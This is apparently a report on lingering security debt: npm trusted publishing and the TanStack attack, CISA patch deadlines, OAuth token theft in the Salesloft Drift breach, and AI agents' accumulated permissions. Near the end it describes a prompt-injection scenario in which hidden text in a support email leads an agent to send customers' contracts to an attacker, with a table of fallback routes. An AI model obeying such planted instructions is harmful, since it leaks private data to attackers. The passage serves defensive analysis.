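GitHub had planned to let adoption of trusted publishing "grow organically" but changed its plan after the worm. It is hard to tell how many packages now use it, because GitHub's July 2026 review of its work on npm lists new features but doesn't give that number. The token limits give maintainers a continuing reason to switch, since those who keep using tokens have to replace them at least four times a year.

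### Stealing a token that lasts minutes

On May 11, 2026, attackers targeted TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages, and published malicious packages through trusted publishing without stealing a stored token. One of TanStack's workflows ran code from changes that outsiders proposed, with permission to write to a shared cache, where pipelines keep files to save time. The attackers used this to plant their own code in the cache. According to Akamai, an internet security company, the release pipeline loaded the poisoned files about eight hours later, after a maintainer accepted a legitimate change. The attackers' code then took the identity token from the build machine's memory.

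Attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* quotes TanStack as saying, "No npm tokens were stolen." A token that expires within minutes was enough, because the attackers' program was already running on the machine when the token arrived. Expiry protects against the misuse of tokens that are stolen from storage or forgotten, but it does little against malicious code inside the pipeline.

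Akamai says that every earlier wave of the worm began with a stolen credential. This time the attackers went after the pipeline, which looks like a response to stored tokens becoming scarcer. However, npm still thought a whole class of those tokens worth cancelling eight days later, so the attackers may simply have found a badly configured workflow and used it. Their method was harder than using a stolen token, because it needed a workflow with a particular mistake and a maintainer who happened to start a release.

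Later attacks show that these conditions are too common. In August, malware spread from one compromised GitHub account to hundreds of packages, according to Underhill (2026), in *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that later that month attackers published ten malicious versions of a programming tool, all with valid provenance. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, describes another such package in September. The provenance records can be accurate in these cases because they show only which pipeline built a package, not whether anyone had tampered with that pipeline.

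GitHub has responded by changing pipeline defaults. Since June 2026, workflows that untrusted people can trigger have had only read access to the shared cache. GitHub also changed its code-fetching component so that it does not fetch outsiders' code in the riskiest situations unless the developer deliberately allows it. GitHub extended this change to older versions of the component, so workflows that refer to it by a version label should get the protection without anyone editing them. Developers who pin an exact commit must update it themselves. Pinning would have protected a project from the tj-actions attack, but it also delays fixes.

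In July, npm stopped running packages' installation scripts automatically, which had been the worm's main way of starting on a new computer. Users can still approve scripts they trust, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). The change takes effect only when users upgrade to the new version of npm, so old installations remain exposed.

Trusted publishing also had a standing permission that attackers could exploit. In step 1, npm recorded only the repository's name, and it did not record the permanent identification number until the repository's first release. If the maintainer renamed or deleted the repository before then, an attacker could claim the old name and publish the package without stealing anything. Bloom Security reported the flaw on June 6, 2026, and found more than 1,500 packages at risk, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens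 npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026).

Since October, GitHub has also made new trusted-publishing configurations expire after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses them to release a version. The first release ties the configuration to the repository's permanent ID number. A maintainer who sets one up more than 48 hours before the first release has to enter the details again.

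## Deadlines for fixing known exploited vulnerabilities

npm could put an expiry date on every publishing token because it runs the registry that accepts them. Nobody has that kind of control over the flaws in ordinary server and office software. The vendor can release a patch, an update that fixes the flaw, but each organization usually has to install it on its own machines, and until it does, the flaw is security debt. In November 2021, the US government gave its civilian agencies fixed dates for patching the flaws that attackers were already using.

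### The catalog of exploited flaws

On November 3, 2021, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 22-01 and opened the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a public list. Under the directive, CISA lists a flaw only if it has a number in the CVE register of publicly known vulnerabilities, there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it, and there is a clear remedy, such as a vendor's update. Attackers had used fewer than 4% of all known vulnerabilities, and CISA wanted agencies to fix those first.

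Agencies had two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE number was assigned before 2021. CISA could adjust these limits. From spring 2022 it mostly allowed three weeks, according to *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024), a study for the security-ratings company Bitsight. CISA granted no waivers. If an agency couldn't fix a machine in time, it had to take the machine off its network.

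The directive covered the systems of civilian executive branch agencies, including those that other organizations ran for them, but not national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems. Companies and state governments could use the catalog as a guide but had no duty to follow it. Agencies reported their progress to CISA, which had to send a yearly status report to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the White House budget office. Embarrassment seems to have been the main sanction, since missing a deadline carried no penalty, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

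The deadlines ran from the date a vulnerability was listed, and by then a patch had often existed for months. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy compared the dates of evidence for a patch and for exploitation in 455 vulnerabilities, mostly in Microsoft and Red Hat products. For 307 of them, the patch came first, by a median of 188 days. Most of the exploitation dates are the dates when CISA's catalog or another one listed the vulnerability, so attacks may have begun much earlier. But an organization that waited for the listing had typically left an available patch uninstalled for about six months.

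The catalog started with 287 flaws and had 1,766 by November 2026. In June 2026, CISA replaced BOD 22-01 with BOD 26-04, according to ExecutiveGov. The catalog remains, but the shortest standard deadline is now three days. Agencies have until December 7, 2026, to meet the new deadlines, so the evidence on how well deadlines work comes from the old ones.

### How long organizations take to patch

The usual baseline for patching without a government deadline is a 2019 analysis of almost 300 companies by the Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security, which sold software for managing vulnerabilities. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) reports that the companies took a median of 100 days to fix a vulnerability after discovering it, and 392 days to fix three quarters of their vulnerabilities. At their early pace, they would have fixed three quarters in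 200 days.

Bitsight found slower times among a much larger group. It scans over the internet, so it sees only publicly reachable machines, and at the time it could detect about 20% of the flaws in the catalog. Edwards used its 2023 data on more than a million organizations, 35% of which had at least one listed flaw that year. The remediation half-life was 174 days for listed flaws and 621 days for unlisted ones.

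Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) reports that organizations fully fixed only 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* gives the sample size as more than 13,000 organizations. Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanning, supplied some of Verizon's data. In Qualys's data, 35% of cases were still open four weeks after CISA listed the flaw (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*).

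| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kenna and Cyentia, via Jacobs and colleagues | All flaws at almost 300 companies | Half fixed in 100 days |
| Edwards, 2023 data | Unlisted flaws visible from the internet | Half fixed in 621 days |
| Edwards, 2023 data | Listed flaws visible from the internet | Half fixed in 174 days |
| Verizon, 2025 data | Listed flaws, each counted as fixed once fully fixed | 26% fixed, with a median of 43 days |
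| Abbasi, 2025 data | Each instance of a listed flaw | 65% fixed four weeks after listing |

The last two rows probably describe much the same work, even though they look contradictory. If a company patches a listed flaw on 99 of its 100 affected computers, Qualys would count 99 fixes and one open case, while Verizon would count the flaw as not fully fixed. Verizon's median also appears to leave out open cases. If organizations had fully fixed half of all listed flaws within 43 days, they would have fixed far more than 26% over the year.

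Slow fixes matter more than they used to. Verizon found that attackers got in through a software vulnerability in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. Vulnerabilities are now the most common way in, ahead of stolen or guessed credentials, which accounted for 13%.

### How much of the difference is due to the deadline

In Bitsight's data, flaws on the list of known exploited vulnerabilities disappeared about 3.5 times as fast as unlisted ones. The binding deadline can explain very little of that gap, because it applied only to US federal agencies, a tiny part of the sample, and almost everyone else who patched a listed flaw did so voluntarily.

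Listed flaws were also more severe. Nearly 60% were rated "critical," the highest level, compared with 30% of unlisted ones. When Edwards compared flaws of equal severity, organizations fixed listed ones 2.6 times as fast if they were rated critical, 1.8 times as fast if "high," and hardly any faster if "medium." CISA also lists only flaws that have a clear remedy, so some unlisted ones may have stayed open because no fix was available.

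Fear of an attack probably explains much of the remaining difference in how quickly organizations fix flaws. On average, they fixed flaws 2.5 times as fast if ransomware gangs had used them, even though every flaw in the catalog has a deadline and evidence of exploitation.

Comparing federal agencies with other organizations on the same listed flaws is more informative. Both groups have the same patches, publicity and reason to worry, but only the agencies have to meet the deadlines. Edwards found that agencies fixed 63% more of the flaws on time than other organizations did, a difference of about 15 percentage points. Agencies fixed critical flaws with a one-week deadline on time in 53.6% of cases, compared with 34.2% for other organizations.

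Even this comparison doesn't fully isolate the deadline's effect. Agencies get weekly scan reports from CISA and a dashboard that marks listed flaws, so part of the difference could come from better information. They are also often large, and Edwards found that organizations with more employees fix listed flaws faster. An earlier directive, BOD 19-02, had also required agencies since 2019 to fix critical and high-severity flaws on internet-facing systems, the only systems Bitsight observes. Agencies may therefore have been fixing flaws faster before the catalog existed.

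The comparison can also understate the catalog's effect. Many companies use the catalog to decide what to patch, and any improvement it produced in both groups doesn't show up in the difference between them. State and local governments would be a closer comparison group than companies. The government sector as a whole was slow, so Edwards infers that these governments are slower than federal agencies. A stronger test would track agencies and similar organizations from before November 2021 and include unlisted flaws.

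The 15 points are a reasonable rough estimate of what a binding deadline adds to a public list when the deadline comes with reporting duties and technical help. That is a substantial gain for a rule without fines, but many flaws still stayed open past their deadlines, even at the agencies.

The deadline was least effective at getting old vulnerabilities fixed. Across all organizations, Bitsight found that Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in software that encrypts web traffic, was fixed on time in only 0.44% of cases. Another 16 flaws in the catalog were never fixed on time in Bitsight's data. Some of these results reflect late measurement. For example, Bitsight could not detect one Microsoft Exchange flaw until September 2023, and by then most of the servers that still had it were neglected.

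### More work, or the same work in a different order

A deadline helps only if somebody has time to meet it. Remediation times show roughly how much of its backlog an organization clears in a month. The companies in the Kenna and Cyentia study fixed half of a group of flaws in 100 days, which means they closed about 19% of the remaining flaws every 30 days. Between day 100 and day 392, the rate fell to about 7%. Bitsight's half-lives imply a rate of about 11% a month for listed flaws and 3% for unlisted ones. These averages are derived from fixing times, so they cannot show how much an organization could close if it had to.

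The Qualys data are better evidence on this because the workload rose suddenly. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of cases linked to listed flaws grew by 78%, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. The share still open after four weeks rose from 27% to 35%. Abbasi concludes that organizations have more work than they can handle and that more staff or tools will not let them catch up. Verizon suggests that the data might be a first measurement of a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on any process that waits for people to assess and approve each change.

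Qualys's numbers don't fit a fixed limit on patching capacity very well. They imply that organizations closed about 216 million cases within four weeks of listing in 2024 and 343 million in 2025, or 59% more. If capacity had stayed at the 2024 level, 59% of the 2025 cases would have remained open after four weeks instead of 35%. Patching can also get faster, since the share open after four weeks fell from about 45% in 2022 to 27% in 2024. Organizations seem able to close more cases when there are more to close, but in 2025 they didn't close enough to keep the open share from rising.

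These totals are a poor measure of staff time, because one automatic update can close thousands of cases. Some of the growth could also come from Qualys scanning more computers. The median organization in Verizon's data had 16 listed flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11, an increase of about 45%, which is below the 78% figure. Qualys also sells automated patching, the remedy Abbasi recommends.

BOD 22-01's deadlines formally added to agencies' work, because CISA told them they still had to fix vulnerabilities outside the catalog. But a team with a full schedule can meet a new deadline only by postponing something else. If teams postponed fixes for unlisted flaws, part of the gap in fix times between listed and unlisted flaws came from changing the order of the work. Changing the order can still be worthwhile, as Stucke's replay of the Apache record showed.

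The directive of June 2026 makes the change of order explicit. CISA (2026) describes it as requiring rapid fixes for high-risk flaws "while deferring action for lower-risk vulnerabilities." An agency now asks four questions about each flaw on each machine:

- Can outsiders reach the machine?
- Is the flaw in the catalog?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the machine?

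If at least three answers are yes, the agency has three days to fix the flaw, as Chris Butera of CISA explained in AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. A flaw can therefore get the shortest deadline without being in the catalog. Less urgent flaws get 14 or 60 days or can wait until the next major upgrade. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency CISA analyzed, 1% of vulnerabilities fell under the three-day limit and 60% could wait for an upgrade.

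The new directive also requires agencies, in the most serious cases, to check whether someone has already broken into the machine. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA's guidance recommends deciding within two hours of a listing whether this check is necessary and finishing a report on it within 72 hours. Agencies must also keep an up-to-date inventory of everything that outsiders can reach.

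Butera said CISA set the deadline at three days rather than 24 hours because agencies should be able to meet it. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalog section at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them today. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic." Bitsight's data support these doubts, since agencies missed the one-week deadline for critical flaws almost half the time. But agencies now have official permission to put off more of their other work, and the time this frees could help.

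The new timelines will also affect some companies. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules mandatory by the same date. CISA has told agencies to review their contracts, so the deadlines may appear in suppliers' contracts.

### Why a permission is harder to put under a deadline

CISA could apply one catalog entry to every agency because a software flaw is the same everywhere. The flaw has a CVE number, and a scanner can usually detect it from a machine's software version. An unneeded permission has no such number and, as with a public bucket, the setting alone doesn't show whether it is a mistake. Two employees' AI agents may both have permission to send mail when only one needs it. An inspector would have to learn what each agent does before calling either permission excessive.

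The fix for a flaw also comes from outside the organization. The vendor writes and tests one patch for all its customers, who can expect their software to do the same job afterwards. Sometimes a patch breaks something, and CISA removes a flaw from the catalog if the update causes more trouble than the flaw. Removing a permission, however, is meant to stop something from working. As with leaked keys, only the organization can find out what depends on the permission, and an official who ordered the removal would get the blame if payroll failed.

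Verizon's data on cloud accounts at outside suppliers fit this explanation. Half of the findings about missing or badly configured multifactor authentication were gone within a month, but it took almost eight months for half of the findings about weak passwords and badly set permissions to disappear. Neither problem involves a patch, so the difference isn't simply between software flaws and settings. Requiring multifactor authentication is nearly always right, whereas the right permission depends on the job. Verizon combines permissions with weak passwords, so the eight months can't be attributed to permissions alone.

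Kevin Greene of BeyondTrust, a company that sells tools for controlling privileged access, told SecurityWeek that the new directive fails to address "privilege debt," meaning excess access that lets an intruder move from one compromised machine to others. Greene argues that organizations can't patch everything but can remove this access to limit the damage. BeyondTrust would benefit from a rule requiring this, but the argument is sound. A patch closes only one way in, but narrower access limits what an intruder can do after getting in by any route, including one nobody has discovered yet.

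The directive does reward one way of narrowing access. An agency that takes a vulnerable machine off the public internet changes the answer to the first question and may get more time. An inspector can check this without knowing what the machine is for. An inspector can also check that a permission has an expiry date without knowing what the permission is for, so a regulator could require expiry dates on all permissions much more easily than it could order the removal of excessive permissions.

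## Third-party app access and the Salesloft Drift breach of 2025

Companies also give apps run by other companies access to their systems. A business that keeps its customer records in Salesforce might connect Salesforce to one app that schedules sales calls and another that answers questions on its website. The supplier of each app stores an access token for every customer, so someone who breaks into the supplier can steal all the tokens at once. In August 2025 attackers used tokens stolen this way from Drift, a chat agent owned by the sales-software company Salesloft.

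### What an app keeps after someone connects it

Connecting an app takes a few clicks. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, administrators connected Drift to Salesforce by opening Drift's settings, clicking "Connect Account," logging in to Salesforce and authorizing the connection. Connecting an app to a Microsoft or Google account is similar, and an employee can often approve the app without asking an administrator.

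This OAuth grant usually gives the app two tokens. The access token gives access to the data and often lasts only about an hour. The refresh token lets the app get new access tokens without further approval, so it determines how long the app keeps its access. By default, a Salesforce refresh token worked until a user or administrator revoked it, according to an older edition of Salesforce's developer guide. *Use the Default Connected App Securely*, from Salesforce, recommends a limit of 90 days or less, but the tokens for Salesforce's own command-line tool never expire unless an administrator changes the setting.

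Microsoft's *Refresh tokens* explains that most of its refresh tokens last 90 days, but an app receives a new one each time it uses the old one. An app that connects once a month can therefore keep its access indefinitely. Microsoft doesn't cancel the old token when it issues the new one, so a stolen copy can keep working.

Changing a password often does not end an app's access, because the app uses a token instead of the password. At Microsoft, tokens keep working after a user changes the password if they belong to a "confidential client," an app that runs on a server and can keep a secret of its own. If an administrator resets the password, the result depends on which Microsoft website the administrator uses. Google revokes tokens for reading mail when the user changes the password, but according to its *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, this applies only to certain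 products and not to programs written in Apps Script, Google's tool for small automations.

The token can also keep working after the employee who approved it leaves. Companies often create a separate account for an app, and that account stays open when the administrator who set it up leaves. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that attackers with stolen passwords very often get in through forgotten service accounts or the accounts of people whose access a company has only partly removed. Many of these accounts have no clear owner.

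Tokens also remain after projects end. Organizations often create apps for temporary or one-time use and rarely remove them, according to Microsoft's *Defending SaaS-based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026). Microsoft gives no figures and sells a tool for finding such apps, but its claim is consistent with how owners treat storage buckets and cloud keys, which they also often leave in place after they stop using them.

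### From a GitHub account to customers' records

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, which found that the intrusion began on March 22, 2025. The attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account with personal access tokens, which let programs act for a developer. Until June they copied code and secrets, added a guest user and set up workflows. They then entered Drift's Amazon cloud account and stole the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other systems.

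Salesloft has not explained how the attackers obtained the GitHub tokens or how they got from GitHub into the Amazon account. Keys left in code may have helped the attackers, since the clean-up included replacing secrets found in code and ending the use of personal access tokens.

The attackers first used the customers' tokens on August 8, four and a half months after the intrusion began. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers exported large amounts of data from Salesforce until at least August 18. They mainly wanted more credentials, and searched the stolen records for passwords, Amazon keys and tokens for the data-storage service Snowflake. On August 9 they also used tokens for a related product, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Elastic, a search-software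 company, found that its Salesforce records were untouched but the attackers had access to one of its mailboxes.

Drift is an AI agent, but the attackers didn't need to fool its language model. They took its tokens and queried Salesforce directly.

Cloudflare (2025), which protects and speeds up websites, published the most detailed account from a victim. The attackers entered its Salesforce system on August 12 and spent hours learning how its support team handled cases. On August 17 they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. They then deleted the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

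Customers had sometimes pasted passwords or keys into their support requests. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, though it saw no sign of misuse. These customers had no dealings with Drift, which Cloudflare used to let website visitors contact it. Drift probably didn't need permission to export every support case for that purpose, so narrower permissions could have limited the theft.

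Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organizations (*Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI*, 2025), but some of them may have lost nothing. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* includes Okta, which sells login systems, among the more than 700 targets, and Okta lost nothing. Okta's later statement that attackers had compromised the applications of more than 700 organizations is therefore too strong. Nearly 40 companies had publicly reported being caught up in the attack when CyberScoop wrote in September. The number that lost data is probably well above 40, since companies don't always announce a theft of sales contacts.

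### Who cut off the access

| Date in 2025 | Who acted | Action |
|---|---|---|
| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce | Revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| August 28 | Google | Reported revoking the Drift Email tokens and disconnecting Drift from Workspace |
| By August 31 | Salesforce | Disconnected all Salesloft products |
| September 5 | Salesloft | Took Drift offline |
| September 7 | Salesforce | Reconnected Salesloft's products except Drift |
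| September 16 | Salesloft | Brought Drift back online |

The Salesforce tokens worked for 12 days after the first known misuse. They could be revoked without waiting for hundreds of customers to act, unlike the cloud keys stolen from CircleCI. But customers who had connected Drift to other systems with API keys had to cancel those keys themselves. Customers also had to find and replace any credentials in the stolen records.

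Customers learned of the problem late. Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare on August 23, three days after the token was revoked and six days after the data was exported. Revoking the token did little about the data already stolen from Cloudflare, but finding the 104 exposed API tokens was still useful.

On August 20, Salesloft asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. Mandiant later concluded that the intrusion lasted until September 5, the day Drift went offline, so customers who reconnected may have given Drift new tokens while the attackers still had some access. Salesloft saw no evidence of continuing malicious activity at the time, and its later updates don't mention any theft of the new tokens. Still, keeping Drift disconnected until the investigation ended would have been safer.

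Salesforce's wider disconnection also affected customers of Salesloft's main product, where Mandiant found evidence only of limited reconnaissance. For at least a week, the product could not exchange records with Salesforce, and its pages for deals and forecasts stopped working. Sales staff could still make calls and send email. Salesforce Ben's *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft Integrations Except Drift Following Hacks* reports that Salesforce kept Drift disconnected after restoring Salesloft's other integrations.

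### Why Okta lost nothing

The attackers also tried a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce system. Salesforce refused it because Okta had restricted connections to approved internet addresses and the attackers' address was not among them, according to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025).

Zscaler, another security company, had no such restriction. The attackers took its customers' names, business contact details, license information and the text of some support cases. Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July, for reasons unrelated to security, but had left the token active. Its security chief, Sam Curry, told CyberScoop that Zscaler planned to retire the token by the end of August and was waiting to make sure that nothing still used it. Organizations usually leave old access in place for this reason, and here a delay of a few weeks gave the attackers time to use the token.

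Two companies are a small sample, but Okta's logs show that the restriction blocked the stolen token. The restriction might not have stopped a more persistent attempt. The attackers had been inside Drift's Amazon account and might have been able to send requests from Drift's approved addresses, but they had little reason to try because they had hundreds of other tokens.

Other Drift customers could have set the same restriction, because Salesforce supported it and Drift had published its IP addresses. Okta has required such controls for critical software since late 2023. Its security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that setting them up can take "days and weeks" of testing and investigation, and that each supplier has to cooperate. Many software services don't offer the option. Companies more often rely on security questionnaires for suppliers, but Salesloft had passed Zscaler's.

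Bradbury would prefer Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), in which the app signs each request with a secret cryptographic key, so a copied token is useless without the key. Okta sells products that support DPoP. DPoP would not stop an attacker who also steals the key or who can run code on the supplier's servers.

### New rules for old and new grants

In July 2025, before the Drift theft, Microsoft began requiring an administrator's approval for third-party apps that read files and sites (Microsoft, 2025). Until then, the default settings let employees approve such apps themselves. Microsoft extended the rule to mail and Teams that autumn and to contacts and tasks in June 2026.

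The rule applies only to organizations that use Microsoft's standard consent policy, and it exempts some popular mail programs. It also leaves most existing app approvals in place. Microsoft told administrators in *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025) that employees who had already approved an app could continue to use it "without interruption." Microsoft (2026) made the same exception for contacts and tasks.

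Salesforce announced its first restriction on app access on August 18, two days before Salesloft revoked the Drift tokens, according to Salesforce Ben's *Salesforce Hardens Connected Apps Security Amid Social Engineering Attacks*. The company was responding to a different fraud, in which callers posing as IT support persuaded employees to authorize a fake copy of Data Loader, a Salesforce tool for moving data in bulk. Since September 2025, most users have been able to authorize only apps that an administrator has installed.

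Salesforce's *Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions* (2025) said installed apps would continue to work, as would most uninstalled apps that users had already authorized. Salesforce advised, but did not require, administrators to review the apps in use, install the ones they trusted and block the others.

Neither company's approval rule would have prevented the Drift theft at a customer that had deliberately connected Drift. Approval rules are more useful against fake apps and against employees who connect apps without thinking.

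In 2026 Salesforce also set requirements for suppliers' existing apps. Under Salesforce's *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps*, any partner's app in use by more than two customers must have four protections:

- A check during login makes an intercepted authorization code useless to a thief.
- Each refresh token works only once, and Salesforce then replaces it.
- A refresh token expires after 30 days without use.
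- Salesforce accepts refresh tokens only from internet addresses that the supplier has registered.

Salesforce can suspend an app that doesn't comply. The published deadline was May 11, 2026, but Lightico (2026), one of the suppliers, told its customers that Salesforce would enforce the rules by June 25. Docusign (2026) was still implementing them into early August. Qlik, a data-analysis company, told users of one product that they had to change a setting and log in to Salesforce again because it could not move their existing connections automatically.

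| Change | Effect on new grants | Effect on existing grants |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, files and sites, 2025 | Administrator must approve | Not specified |
| Microsoft, mail and Teams, 2025 | Administrator must approve | None |
| Salesforce, uninstalled apps, 2025 | Blocked for most users | Most continue to work |
| Microsoft, contacts and tasks, 2026 | Administrator must approve | None |
| Salesforce, partner apps, 2026 | Four protections required | Four protections required |

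Under the 2026 requirements, each supplier registers its addresses once for all its customers, which spares those customers much of the work that Okta did for itself. Salesforce could require this because suppliers need access to its platform, much as npm could set limits for everyone who publishes there. Shopify, which hosts online stores, has been more cautious. Its *Expiring offline access tokens required for new public apps starting April 1st* exempts every app created before April 1, 2026.

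Salesforce's protections still leave gaps. The address rule covers refresh tokens, so a thief may be able to use a stolen access token from another address until it expires. The 30-day limit restarts whenever the app uses its token, so an app that copies records every night keeps its access even if the customer has forgotten about it. The limit might not have protected Zscaler, because Drift could have last used the token less than 30 days before the theft.

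None of these changes narrows the scope of an existing grant or requires anyone to check whether the grant is still needed, so customers have to do both themselves.

### Gainsight and Klue

In autumn 2025, attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, which makes software for managing customer relationships. Salesforce revoked all the tokens for Gainsight's apps and temporarily removed the apps from its marketplace, according to teiss' *Salesforce revokes Gainsight app tokens after detecting unauthorized access attempts*.

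Google knew of more than 200 Salesforce systems that the theft might have affected. Particle.news' *Salesforce Revokes Gainsight Tokens as Breach Scope Disputed* reports that Gainsight's chief executive said only a handful of customers had confirmed losing data. The two figures count different things, and investigators may not yet have found every theft.

The criminal group ShinyHunters told reporters that it had gained access to 285 Salesforce systems using secrets stolen in the Drift breach. The group has reason to exaggerate, but if its claim is true, at least one credential exposed in August still worked about two months later, despite Google's advice to replace them all.

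Okta was also a Gainsight customer and again reported no loss. It credited the same controls that had protected it in August. Gainsight, like Drift, had published its IP addresses before the attack.

The next large theft came in June 2026 at Klue, which gathers information about its customers' competitors. ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* (2026) cites the security company Huntress, which found that attackers got in on June 11 with a test credential that Klue had stopped using but never disabled. They then added code to Klue's systems to collect customers' tokens. Salesforce disconnected Klue on June 17.

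Klue's breach came a month after Salesforce's published deadline for the four protections but before the final date Lightico gave. It is unclear whether Klue had adopted them. Single-use refresh tokens might not have helped much, because code running inside Klue's systems could collect each replacement as it arrived, as the malicious code in TanStack's build pipeline did.

Platforms can now disconnect a compromised supplier quickly, but the Klue breach suggests that suppliers have been slower to remove their own old credentials. One forgotten test credential gave access to tokens for at least nine services, including Salesforce, SharePoint, Google Drive, Slack and Zoom, according to a *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms. Salesforce could disconnect Klue from its platform, but Klue, its customers or the other services had to cancel the remaining tokens.

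## Permissions given to AI agents in 2025 and 2026

A supplier like Salesloft builds an app for a fixed purpose and can work out in advance what data the app needs. People use an AI agent for tasks as they arise, and they often give it enough access to cover tasks they haven't thought of yet. Much of that access comes from accounts and permissions that predate the agent.

### How excess access builds up

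The simplest way to set up an agent is to let it run under the account of the employee who starts it. A coding agent on a developer's laptop can then usually open the same files and run the same commands as the developer. Those files often include credentials. GitGuardian studied the data that one wave of the Shai-Hulud worm stole and counted 33,185 different secrets from 6,943 machines, or nearly five per machine. Build systems made up 59% of the machines, so the average for laptops may differ.

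Office assistants also use the employee's access. Microsoft's Copilot can draw on any file that the employee's account can open, including files that somebody shared too widely years ago. An employee is unlikely to come across a badly shared salary list they have never heard of, but an assistant can find it when answering a question about pay. Old sharing mistakes therefore become easier to exploit even if nobody grants a new permission. Syskit, which sells tools for managing access to Microsoft 365, surveyed 327 IT and security managers in the US and UK. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a third had files shared with "Everyone."

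Other agents run on a service account, which is an account for programs instead of people. Suppose a company creates one for an agent that pays invoices and later reuses it for an agent that answers customers' questions. The account now needs access to both the payment system and the customer records, so each agent can reach both. Separate accounts would prevent this but take more work. In a survey described in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), half of respondents said it takes at least a day to set up and maintain a typical agent's login, and another 32% didn't know.

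An agent's access also grows as people connect more tools to it. Each connection adds its own token, and the agent can use all of its tokens together. Someone who approves a calendar connection in June may not know that a colleague connected a file store in March.

Finally, agents keep the access they were given for a pilot. Teams make that access broad so that a missing permission won't spoil the test. If the test goes well, people start to depend on the agent, and narrowing its access could break something. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says that organizations plan to lock an agent down once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes."

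Companies have paused or dropped about 30% of their AI agent pilots, often without removing the agents' credentials, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit that promotes good security practice, calls this "retirement debt." Only 21% of the 418 IT and security professionals it surveyed had a formal process for retiring agents. Token Security, which sells tools for controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

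### Three reasonable permissions that leak a contract

Suppose a company connects an agent to its public support mailbox in January to summarize complaints. In March, the company lets the agent open the contracts folder to check what each customer has bought. In May, it lets the agent send replies because staff are tired of copying and pasting them. Each permission helps the agent do its job, and a manager reviewing any one of them would have good reason to approve it.

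An attacker can now steal a contract without a password or a software flaw:

1. The attacker sends the support address an ordinary question. Hidden text in the message asks for the contracts of the company's three largest customers, supposedly for a legal review.
2. The agent reads the message and wrongly treats the hidden text as instructions.
3. It finds the contracts, which its token allows it to open.
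4. It sends them to the attacker in a normal reply. The mail log shows only that the company's own agent answered a message.

Narrowing any one of the permissions makes the attack harder, but the attacker still has some options.

| Change | What the attacker could still try |
|---|---|
| The agent stops reading outside mail | Put the instructions in a web page or shared document that the agent reads |
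| The agent can open only the contracts of the customer who wrote | Take over a customer's mailbox and get that customer's contracts |
| The agent can send mail only to colleagues | Make the agent send a colleague a false request or a harmful link |

The number of routes by which private data can get out grows quickly as people connect tools to an agent. An agent that reads from *u* sources that outsiders can write to, opens *p* private stores and sends through *o* channels has *u* × *p* × *o* such routes. Two sources, three stores and two channels make 12 routes. Adding a chat program as a third channel makes 18, though the person approving the program sees only one new permission.

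*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) calls this parasitic tool chaining. It is a problem for the rule of least privilege because people usually apply that rule to one permission at a time, and the support agent needs each of its permissions.

### What researchers have measured

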